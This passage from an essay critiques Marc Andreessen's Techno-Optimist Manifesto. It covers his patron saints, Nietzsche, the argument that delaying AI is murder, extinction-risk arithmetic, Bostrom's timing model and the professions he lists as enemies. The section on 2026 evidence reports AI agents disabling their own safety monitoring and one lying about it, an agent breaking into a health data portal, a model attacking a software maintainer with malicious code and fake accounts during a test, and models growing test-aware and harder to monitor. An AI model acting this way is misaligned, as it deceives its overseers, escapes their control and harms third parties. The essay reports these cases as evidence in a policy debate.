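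The manifesto's politics also differ from fascism on the main points. Mussolini's formula was everything within the state and nothing outside it. Andreessen names "statism, authoritarianism, collectivism" as enemies, wants free speech, and says that strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace". He does tell a story of decline and renewal that blames a corrupt elite for the decline, but many democratic politicians tell such stories, as well as fascists.

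Most of the other saints are liberals in the older sense, people who favour free trade, free speech and limited government. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, for example, holds a chair of liberal thought at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and writes about feminism, which Marinetti wanted to fight. Ludwig von Mises had to flee the Nazis.

The liberals' record is open to criticism, however. In 1927 Mises credited fascism with having saved European civilisation for the moment, though he warned that it would be a fatal error to see it as more than an emergency measure. Mussolini's government nominated another saint, Vilfredo Pareto, to the Italian senate in 1923. Third Bit notes that George Gilder, a favourite speaker at technology conferences in the 1990s, considered feminism a catastrophe. Most of the saints are indeed liberals, but that doesn't explain why Marinetti is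 on the list.

Andreessen most likely loved Marinetti's language and didn't mind his politics enough to leave him off the list. That is a fair criticism of Andreessen's judgment, but a much less serious charge than fascism. With the phrase "reactionary futurism", Ezra Klein at least tries to describe what is in the text.

Virginia Postrel, one of the saints, has objected to Marinetti. She defended open-ended progress against people who want to control it in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), and she recommended the manifesto to her readers. In *The Future Two Perspectives*, she says she considered taking issue with Marinetti's inclusion when she first shared it. She thinks the Futurists "were better artists than they were thinkers", and she rejects his call for war for its own sake and his wish to destroy museums that hold the things she loves best in the world. To her, he stands for a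 modern rage to destroy what earlier people made instead of building on it. Marinetti also wanted to burn libraries, which conflicts with Andreessen's statement that "we owe the past". Postrel's objection is more damaging to Andreessen than the charge of fascism because it comes from an ally and concerns progress itself.

When a listener to the podcast asked which point had caused the most controversy, neither Andreessen nor Horowitz mentioned Marinetti. Horowitz said he had expected the economics to cause the most. Andreessen said that most of the attacks "have been on me", more than on the ideas, and that he would like "a better class of critic".

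### Nietzsche and the Last Man

Andreessen is much more open about Nietzsche's influence. He titles one section "Becoming Technological Supermen", quotes a long passage about the "Last Man" to describe the enemy, and says that people who fear technology suffer from "ressentiment".

The superman and the last man both come from the opening of *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883). Zarathustra, a wandering teacher, tells a crowd in a marketplace that humanity should produce something higher than itself, the *Übermensch* or superman. The crowd laughs, so he tries to shame them by describing the superman's opposite, the last man, who wants only comfort, avoids every risk and believes he has discovered happiness. The crowd shouts that it would rather have the last man.

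Andreessen leaves some lines out of the quotation and ends it before the crowd answers. In one omitted line, the last men abandon the places where life is hard, because they need warmth. Elsewhere in the manifesto, he counts indoor heating among technology's triumphs.

City Journal describes the last man as a by-product of technological abundance and expects that Nietzsche would have dismissed techno-optimism as another version of Christianity, with engineers building the Kingdom of Heaven on Earth. An essay in The Point goes further and argues that Andreessen's technological supermen would themselves be last men. On this reading, Nietzsche's superman can live with suffering and still love life, without ending it. When Zarathustra comes across a shepherd choking on a snake, the shepherd bites off its head and jumps up laughing, without the help of any invention.

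Both critics read Nietzsche well, but Andreessen fears comfort too. On the podcast he imagined people who no longer had to work spending their days on the couch with snacks, drugs and a PlayStation, and called this "the existence of a cow". In the manifesto he ranks the satisfaction of building something above wealth and fame. He wants abundance to leave people free to strive. But he also expects them to keep having useful work, because he believes markets guarantee high employment whatever machines can do. That claim is one of the weakest in the manifesto, and if it is wrong, his programme could turn a very large number of people into Nietzsche's last men.

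Nietzsche also comes up in arguments about fascism. Mussolini admired him, and the Nazis claimed him with the help of his sister, who controlled his papers. Nietzsche despised German nationalism and antisemitism, but also democracy and equality. Bertrand Russell, who is also on Andreessen's list of saints, counted Nietzsche among the ancestors of fascism in a 1935 essay.

Andreessen adopts Nietzsche's ambition but drops most of his hierarchy. He wants to make "everyone rich", which Nietzsche would have found vulgar, and he cut the lines in which the last men find ruling and obeying too much trouble. His other remarks are less egalitarian. The Point reports that on a 2022 podcast he called Elon Musk the closest thing we have to an *Übermensch* and admired his dictatorial way of running companies. Admiring a domineering boss is very different from wanting a dictator, but it fits badly with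 the manifesto's praise for people who make decisions locally.

*Ressentiment* is Nietzsche's word for the bitterness of weak people who turn their envy into a moral code. Andreessen uses it to explain why people hold "mistaken values" about technology, and he offers to help them out of their "labyrinth of pain". But a bitter person can still be right about a danger. Andreessen has complained that critics attacked him more than his ideas, so he should see why calling them bitter is a poor way to answer them.

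Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of innovation and one of Andreessen's patron saints, had a better explanation for why people resist technology. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), he studied 600 years of resistance to new products, from coffee to genetically modified crops, and found that people mostly resist a technology when they expect to lose income, status or a way of life to it. American musicians went on strike against the record companies in 1942 because they feared recorded music would replace live performers, and many performers did lose work to it.

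## Artificial intelligence, existential risk and the claim that delay is murder

Juma's explanation fits musicians who fear for their wages better than it fits computer scientists who fear that AI will kill everyone. The manifesto makes its harshest accusation against people who want to slow AI down. Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" are "a form of murder".

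404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* applies the claim to regulation, but Andreessen's wording also covers voluntary deceleration, such as the six months OpenAI spent testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

### The argument in four steps

Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. AI will prevent many deaths.
2. Slowing AI down delays this, so people die who would have lived.
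3. Letting people die by causing such a delay is like killing them.
4. So slowing AI down is like murder.

The first step is very likely true, though "many" is vague. Andreessen mentions car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, and Waymo reports that its driverless cars have had far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers. But road accidents cause about 2 percent of all deaths. To prevent a tenth of all deaths, AI would have to prevent all road deaths and nearly half of cancer deaths.

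The word "any" makes the second step too strong. Meyer asked in Fortune (2023) whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine, and few people were. Even the pause letter would not have affected the software hospitals use to read scans. Separating AI for science from other AI is harder now, because general-purpose models have begun to do serious research, and holding them back would slow some science too.

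Andreessen has since given another reason to doubt the second step. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he warns that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, not technological. According to the summary of a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change in a messy world of 8 billion people. If trials and hospital budgets hold up a cure for ten years, a model that arrives a year late may delay the cure by much less than a year.

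He could answer that in that case the regulators are the killers. AIDS activists made that accusation in October 1988, when they surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator. Their accusation had some merit, and the agency later sped up its approval of drugs for deadly diseases. But delays can also save lives. In 1960 and 1961 the same agency held up thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American. Marcus lists thalidomide among the failures that Andreessen leaves out.

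### Failing to save and blocking a rescue

Murder usually means killing someone unlawfully and on purpose. The people who signed the pause letter didn't want cancer patients to die, so Andreessen must intend a looser moral comparison.

Some philosophers would accept part of Andreessen's claim that delay is murder. In 1975 James Rachels imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the child in the bath. The other goes in meaning to do the same, finds that the child has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first. If he was right, letting someone die can be as bad as killing. But the second man wants the child dead and could save him without harming anyone, whereas people who want to slow AI down think that AI itself may kill people.

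Failing to save a life can't always be murder, because then nearly everyone would be a murderer. A few thousand dollars given to a good malaria charity will save a life on average, and a venture firm that funds a photo-sharing app could have funded a drug company instead.

Andreessen has a stronger case if he treats delay as obstruction. A government that bans a medical AI is more like someone who holds back a lifeguard than a bystander who fails to dive in, and most people would judge holding back the lifeguard almost as harshly as drowning the swimmer.

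Suppose, though, that the lifeguard is about to launch a boat that might explode and kill everybody on the beach. It could be reasonable to hold him back while a mechanic checks the engine, even if a swimmer drowns in the meantime. If he launches anyway and the boat explodes, he has killed people who never agreed to the risk. The difference between killing and failing to save then counts against Andreessen, because the people who hurry are the ones who may kill. Whether to hold the lifeguard back depends on how likely an explosion is and how much the mechanic can do to prevent one.

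### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay costs 6 million lives. That is a terrible number, and anyone who calls for a pause should be willing to say it. Andreessen leaves out the other side of the account, which is that AI might kill everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, the two sides balance when

cut in the chance of everyone's death = 6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points

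A delay that lowered the risk from 5 percent to 4.93 percent would therefore prevent about as many deaths as it caused. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.

The result changes in proportion to the number of deaths AI would prevent:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in a year's delay | Cut in risk needed to break even |
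|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.6 million | 0.007 percentage points |
| 10 percent | 6 million | 0.07 percentage points |
| 50 percent | 30 million | 0.37 percentage points |
| 100 percent | 60 million | 0.73 percentage points |

Counting years of life instead of lives makes delay easier to justify, unless AI also makes people live much longer. Suppose each person saved by AI gains 15 years, while the average person alive has 40 left. The break-even point for preventing a tenth of deaths then falls to about 0.03 percentage points.

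Other changes raise the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay. A delay makes AI safer only if somebody uses the time well. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of that, the cut has to be 0.7 percentage points when it happens. A badly designed pause could also increase the risk, for example by handing the lead to a more careless developer. An increase of 0.07 points would double the expected deaths from the delay, from 6 million to 12 million.

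These figures count only people now alive. Extinction would also prevent all future births, and if the birth rate stays near its present level, more than 10 billion people will be born over the next century. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to bring people into existence is a loss. Andreessen presumably thinks it is, since he hopes for 50 billion people. Anyone who holds that view should accept a delay for an even smaller cut in risk.

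### Existential risk as an enemy

Andreessen could rebut this arithmetic by showing that the risk is practically zero or that delay can't reduce it, but he attempts neither in the manifesto. He puts "existential risk" first among the twelve labels on his enemies list without explaining the term or giving a reason to think the danger unreal. He comes closest when he calls *Terminator* a version of the Prometheus myth, says he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse", and promises that people will always be the masters of technology, but these statements only express confidence.

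The label also fits badly with his story of a six-decade campaign "against technology and against life", since people who worry about extinction want human life to continue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into wide use in a 2002 paper, and he has long been enthusiastic about technologies that would extend human life.

The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the manifesto's patron saints, also worried about whether humanity could survive technology. In his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", he wrote that the dangers of new technology came from the same powers that made it useful, so nobody could remove one and keep the other. He expected attempts at prohibition to fail. Andreessen could have used that argument, but he would have had to admit that von Neumann's question was a serious one.

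### The June essay and Dwarkesh Patel's reply

Andreessen told the *Stratechery* podcast that he wrote his June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). Under the heading "AI Risk #1: Will AI kill us all?", he calls this fear a category error (Andreessen, 2023). He argues that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone, because it isn't alive and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". He adds that people own and control AI, as they do any other technology.

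Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen that February, answered the June essay in "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", four months before the manifesto appeared. The piece takes up the essay's claims about category errors, China and Sam Bankman-Fried. Some later accounts mistake it for a reply to the manifesto and say that Andreessen blocked Patel on Twitter because of it. Andreessen did block Patel, and readers commenting under the piece already mention it.

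Patel's objections still apply to the manifesto, because Andreessen repeated his conclusion there without the argument for it. Patel pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant didn't want it to melt down, so a disaster can happen without anyone wanting it. He also thought AI could become more powerful than any human. Whether AI is alive hardly matters, since a chess program can beat a person without being alive.

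One of Andreessen's defenders in the comments compared regulating AI to regulating lasers in case somebody built one that could cut through the Earth's core. The point was that imagining a machine doesn't show that anyone can build it. This was a fair reply in 2023, when language models could do little without a person typing the next instruction, but it is much weaker now that the same kind of model works by itself for hours.

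### Nate Silver's 84 percent

Nate Silver, the election forecaster, discusses the manifesto in *On the Edge* (2024), his book about people who take risks for a living. He counted about 108 statements in it and agreed with 84 percent of them. He thought the others were exaggerated, and he objected to accelerationism where AI might threaten humanity's survival. 80,000 Hours interviewed him about the book, including its treatment of AI.

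That is a generous score from a critic, but a tally gives every statement the same weight. Silver's objection concerns extinction, and a mistake about that can outweigh being right about electric lighting, Adam Smith and the price of pencils, because nobody may be left to correct it.

*Why does everyone hate data centers?*, an interview on Silver's website, bluntly describes the industry's pitch as a 10 percent chance of destroying the world, "but trust us, the upside is really high". A 10 percent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 million expected deaths. If each year of delay causes 6 million deaths, it would take about 137 years of delay to cause as many.

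### Bostrom's case for hurrying

The best argument for Andreessen's side now comes from Bostrom, who did more than anyone to make existential risk a respectable subject. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares developing it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. Waiting has its own death toll, which he puts at 170,000 people a day.

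His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a friendly superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in a given year is about 0.07 percent. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

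(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Few people who want to slow AI down want to give it up for ever, so the more useful models are about timing. Safety research lowers the risk while people wait, and meanwhile some of them die. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

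Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. A short wait is best if safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. A long delay makes sense only if the rate of progress is in between and the risk starts high.

If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's numbers give a best delay of about eight months. But he sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 1 in 40, to match the 40 years that the average person has left. That rate would mean about 560,000 deaths a day, more than three times the number he gives. The real rate is lower because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the real rate of about 0.76 percent a year, the same formula gives a delay of about eleven years, or closer to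 ten if we allow for today's population aging during the delay.

The gap narrows under some of Bostrom's other assumptions. If life after superintelligence is twice as good, and people discount the future by 3 percent a year, delay harms even those who survive it. The best choice is then to launch at once under Bostrom's death rate, or to wait a little over two years under the real one. In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he sensibly advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

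Bostrom's more detailed models don't support Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration" of AI will cost lives, either. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself. He often finds it best to move quickly until that point and then pause for some months or a few years, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If he is right, a well-timed delay would save lives, even counting only people alive today.

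Bostrom's account of how a pause could go wrong supports Andreessen more strongly. Work might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading company uses its lead for extra precautions, since that ends when a rival catches up. These are good reasons to be careful about how governments slow AI down, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

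### Objections to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as accelerationism. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from rapid AI development than most people, but he says he would like to reach 65 without dying in an AI apocalypse.

Häggström's reaction shows a weakness in the comparison with surgery, since a heart patient decides for himself, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for everybody. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour speed. But a healthy 20-year-old who would rather wait still could not opt out.

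A reader of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected that people care about more than their own years of life. They also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a later date, but added that concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. A critic in the same debate said that society shouldn't base its decisions on existing people alone. Bostrom replied that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about people in other countries. His reply accurately describes how governments behave but doesn't justify it.

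How long a delay is justified depends most on how much future generations count. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that if they count fully, even a very long delay can be worthwhile for a small reduction in existential risk. He hasn't withdrawn that argument, but he left it out of the new paper and says he may never write the sequel. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even larger ones. If that is right, the person who decides when to launch may take more risk than everyone else should want.

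Andreessen's argument also depends on AI's medical benefits more than he seems to realise. In 2024 the economist Charles Jones calculated how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. If a second car adds much less to a person's life than the first, abundance alone justifies very little risk. Jones found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

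### The evidence of 2026

AI-designed medicines have reached the last stage of testing. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with generative AI. In an earlier trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres over twelve weeks among those on the highest dose and fell by about 20 among those on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small, and many drugs fail in Phase 3. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well.

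Rentosertib supports the first step of the murder argument but weakens the second. Insilico was already testing the drug in people in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the pause proposed in the 2023 letter wouldn't have delayed it. AI has shortened the search for a molecule, but patients must still take the drug for months before anyone knows whether it works.

Mathematics has no such bottleneck, and AI has made remarkable progress there. *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) was already reporting on AI proofs at the frontier of the subject in February. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer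 checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). This is strong evidence for Andreessen's view of AI as a "universal problem solver". It raises the likely harm from a long delay, because models that can do this may soon find treatments that people would have missed, although certifying a cancer drug would take much longer than a day.

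Evidence on the other side appeared the same year. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. One agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI described two more cases on 20 October, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. In these cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

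In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran the project. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute says that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack if told that the target was a real and unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

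These incidents don't come close to showing that AI will kill everyone. The Australian prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, and OpenAI published its cases itself, which is how an industry learns from mistakes. But the incidents seriously weaken Andreessen's argument of June 2023. An agent doesn't have to be alive to switch off its monitoring, and in these cases its owners' control failed.

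They also bear on r, the rate at which safety improves, which matters more to the case for delay than any figure for lives saved. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed its test, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside the laboratory. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which removes one of the main ways to check what they are doing. If that trend outweighs the improvements, r is negative, and another year of building stronger models would leave people less safe.

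## The enemies: trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management and precaution

In the section of the manifesto called "The Enemy", Andreessen says that a "mass demoralization campaign" has gone on for six decades under twelve names, and that it rests on "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism". Several of the twelve are names for the job of testing what a machine might do to people. The table lists each name with the people who introduced the idea or made it widely known.

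| Name | Meaning | Early source |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | A risk of extinction or permanent ruin | Nick Bostrom, 2002 |
| Sustainability | Using resources no faster than they renew | A Saxon mining official writing on forestry, 1713 |
| ESG | Judging investments on environmental, social and governance grounds | Banks and insurers working with the UN, 2004 |
| Sustainable Development Goals | Seventeen aims for 2030, such as ending extreme poverty | The UN's member states, 2015 |
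| Social responsibility | Duties of a company beyond profit | American business writers, 1950s |
| Stakeholder capitalism | Running companies for workers and customers as well as shareholders | Klaus Schwab of the World Economic Forum, 1971 |
| Precautionary Principle | Acting against serious harm before the science is certain | German environmental law, 1970s |
| Trust and safety | Protecting users of online services from fraud and abuse | eBay, around 2000 |
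| Tech ethics | Working out whom a technology may harm | The mathematician Norbert Wiener, around 1950 |
| Risk management | Finding and limiting possible losses | Corporate insurance buyers, 1950s |
| De-growth | Deliberately shrinking production | The French writer André Gorz, 1972 |
| The limits of growth | The claim that resources and pollution will stop growth | MIT researchers for the Club of Rome, 1972 |

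Gorz was a Marxist, though a critic of the Soviet system, so de-growth is the strongest example of the communist ancestry Andreessen alleges. Other examples are hard to find. Communist governments were devoted to heavy industry, and in 1954 the Soviet Union connected the world's first nuclear power station to a public grid. Andreessen himself told Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, that a big argument for communism before 1940 was that technological progress would finally make it work.

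In the same interview he traced the hostile mentality back as far as 140 years, much longer than six decades. He may mean the habit of experts deciding what is good for everyone else. That habit exists, but many bishops and company directors have also had it.

"Campaign" is also a strange word for people who want such different things. A bank's risk managers try to protect its profits, while supporters of de-growth want the economy to shrink. One of the Sustainable Development Goals calls for growth of at least 7 percent a year in the poorest countries. What Andreessen describes to Pethokoukis sounds more like widespread disapproval than a coordinated effort. He says journalists, officials, activists and some executives keep telling company founders that they are bad people for trying to build something, and that the founders feel it.

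### The second list

The thirteen "Our enemy is" sentences that follow are less provocative. The enemies they list include stagnation, bureaucracy, corruption, monopolies, cartels and "speech control", and many of the industry's critics would oppose most of these too. Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, told 404 Media that today's critics want to stop "the worst abuses of monopolization".

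The Precautionary Principle and de-growth are on both lists, so Andreessen plainly rejects both. Trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management appear only on the first, in quotation marks, as names the campaign has used. VentureBeat reported that he had singled out "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" teams as enemies, but he doesn't mention teams. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) took the quotation marks to mean that these are fine ideas taken too far. That is probably the best reading, and it is close to what he says in interviews. But the manifesto gives no example of trust and safety or risk management done well, so a reader can't tell how much of either he would keep.

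### Bad ideas or bitter people?

Andreessen begins by writing, "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas," but he doesn't keep to this distinction. A few lines later he says "our elites" have a "nihilistic wish" for, among other things, "more suffering and death", and anyone who really wished for that would be a bad person. He then diagnoses the people "captured" by these ideas with Nietzsche's *ressentiment*.

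The diagnosis doesn't strictly contradict the opening line, since a person can be bitter without being wicked. But it explains why opponents are wrong without first showing that they are. C. S. Lewis mocked this move in the 1940s and called it "Bulverism." Andreessen's critics make the same mistake when they explain his views by his investments and stop there.

In the interview, Andreessen offered a better theory, based on the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers, two groups that gained from Prohibition in the United States. The Baptists sincerely thought alcohol was evil, and the bootleggers wanted to sell it without legal competition. Andreessen thinks people who sincerely worry about AI are providing cover for large companies that want rules too expensive for start-ups to follow. This theory credits the worriers with honest motives, and it can be tested. OpenAI's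 chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, as the theory predicts. By 2025, though, OpenAI's president was funding the same super PAC as Andreessen's firm, a16z, and that PAC campaigns against strict AI laws.

### What the three professions do

People who work in trust and safety write a platform's rules, remove what breaks them, hear appeals, investigate organised abuse and answer requests from the police. A typical case is financial sextortion. A criminal poses as a girl on Instagram, persuades a teenage boy to send a naked picture, and threatens to send it to his friends unless he pays. In July 2024 Meta said it had removed about 63,000 Nigerian accounts involved in financial sextortion.

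The work also makes trade possible. Suppose a buyer on an auction site values a camera at $110 and the price is $100. If the chance that the seller is a fraud is p, the purchase is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × 110 > 100

which requires p to be below about 9 percent. If one seller in ten is a crook, the buyer stays away and honest sellers lose the sale. If the site gets fraud down to one in a hundred, the sale goes ahead. Andreessen's "willing buyer meets willing seller" depends, on the internet, on somebody doing this.

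Tech ethics is a looser term. In companies it mostly means asking who a product could hurt and then checking. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people's sex from photographs. The programs were wrong for at most 1 percent of light-skinned men but for up to about 35 percent of dark-skinned women. The companies they named released more accurate versions within about a year. This example does not seem to fit the manifesto's claim that tech ethics is part of a demoralisation campaign.

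Risk managers list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how damaging each event is, and decide what to prevent, insure against or accept. Venture capital depends on this. If each start-up has a 10 percent chance of great success, a fund that backs one company fails nine times in ten. If the start-ups' fates are independent, a fund that backs 30 has only about a 4 percent chance (0.9³⁰) of missing every time. Andreessen can believe "in risk, in leaps into the unknown" because his firm spreads its investments across many companies.

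Andreessen's own industry had recently seen a failure of risk management. Silicon Valley Bank, where many start-ups kept their cash, put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It then had no chief risk officer for most of 2022, while rates were rising fast. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion on a single day in March 2023, and the bank failed. Axios instead cited FTX, the crypto exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was on trial for fraud when the manifesto came out.

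Axios also charged Andreessen with inconsistency, because his firm has a written code of ethics and he sits on the board of Meta. The code is weak evidence, since American law requires registered investment advisers to have one. His board seat is stronger evidence, because Meta has said that about 40,000 people work on its safety and security, and its board has a committee for risk oversight. He may have argued there for a smaller operation, but he also had fifteen years on the board in which to object to trust and safety as such, if he thought it was an attack on technology.

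### Censorship and vetoes

The manifesto's defenders can point to real failures. Platforms moderate so many posts that mistakes are inevitable. Suppose a platform checks a billion posts a day, and one in a thousand breaks the rules. If its software catches 95 percent of the bad posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones, it will remove 950,000 posts correctly and about 10 million by mistake. Even if it wrongly flags only one good post in ten thousand, about a tenth of all removals will be mistakes. Meta gave a similar estimate in January 2025, when it said that one or two of every ten removals may have been errors.

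Some of the mistakes were political. Twitter blocked links to a *New York Post* article about Hunter Biden's laptop three weeks before the 2020 election, and its chief executive soon admitted that this was wrong. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the Covid-19 virus was man-made, a question scientists still argue about. Mark Zuckerberg later complained that the Biden administration had pressed Meta to take down posts about Covid, including jokes. Andreessen has since extended the worry to AI. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* quotes him as calling AI censorship "a million times more dangerous" than censorship on social media. The number is rhetoric, but if most people come to get their information from a handful of chatbots, the people who write the chatbots' rules will have enormous influence.

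Ethics review can go wrong as well. In the 2000s hospitals in Michigan adopted a short checklist for inserting tubes into patients' veins, and infections from the tubes fell by about two-thirds. In late 2007 a federal ethics office halted the programme because the researchers tracking the results hadn't gone through full ethics review or asked patients for consent. It relented a few months later, after a public outcry. Nobody in the office wanted people to die of infections, but it could stop the programme without being responsible for the patients who would have benefited.

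These cases are good arguments for appeals, deadlines and published reasons, but not for removing all moderators or reviewers. Andreessen gave a fair reason to keep some when he told Pethokoukis that technologists and the things they build are "deeply flawed".

### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known statement of the Precautionary Principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at the UN's Earth Summit in 1992. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists further elements found in stronger versions, including a duty to act in the face of uncertainty and a "reverse burden of proof", under which whoever wants to introduce something must first provide evidence that it is safe.

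If a factory wants to discharge a new chemical into a river, and two of the five available studies suggest that it kills fish, the weak version of the precautionary principle allows the government to restrict the chemical before the evidence is conclusive. Under the strongest version, the factory may not discharge any of the chemical until it has proved it harmless.

Andreessen writes that the principle "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". This is a fair criticism of the strongest version. Nobody could have proved fire harmless, because it isn't. Nor can anyone prove complete harmlessness about anything, a point Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Groundwater Protection in Selected Countries* concedes in so many words. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how far short the evidence must fall. If n people try a product and none is hurt, then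 with 95 percent confidence

risk of harm per person < 3 ÷ n

A trial of 3,000 people with no injuries shows only that the risk of injury is probably below one in a thousand. Showing that it is probably below one in a million would take an injury-free trial of 3 million people.

The strongest version also contradicts itself, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued. Banning a technology has dangers too, so a rule that forbids anything not proven safe would also forbid the ban. Such a rule can even weaken protection. The Danish text cites the American Clean Air Act of 1970, which required an "ample margin of safety" for hazardous pollutants, even if that meant no emissions at all. Regulators were reluctant to close whole industries, so they set standards for only seven pollutants in twenty years.

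None of this applies to the version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, which doesn't require proof of safety and covers only serious threats and cost-effective measures. Andreessen doesn't specify which version he is attacking in the manifesto, but in interviews he defines the principle as the strong version.

It can be sensible to demand more proof of safety for some products than for others. Quiggin observes that most people want precaution for new medicines and hardly anyone wants it for new restaurant menus. A bad dish makes a few diners ill that evening and the restaurant changes the recipe, but harm from a drug may take years to show and may be permanent. Even drug regulators ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks in the trials that companies can realistically run, rather than requiring proof that a drug is harmless.

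The strongest evidence for precaution is a history of ignored warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and Britain didn't ban the last forms of it until 1999. Scientists warned in 1974 that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut them, before the science was complete, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

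The agency chose hazards that turned out to be real, which makes precaution look better than a random sample would. It also argues that the burdens of prevention are visible and immediate, while the harms of doing nothing are vague and come later. Andreessen argues almost the reverse. Borrowing from the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, he told Pethokoukis that people see the risks of a technology but not what they lose without it. Each is right about some cases, but neither kind of unseen harm is a general reason to favor or oppose precaution. Asbestos killed people decades after they breathed it in, and nobody can name the patients who would have lived if a drug had come out sooner.

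### Who invented it, and why?

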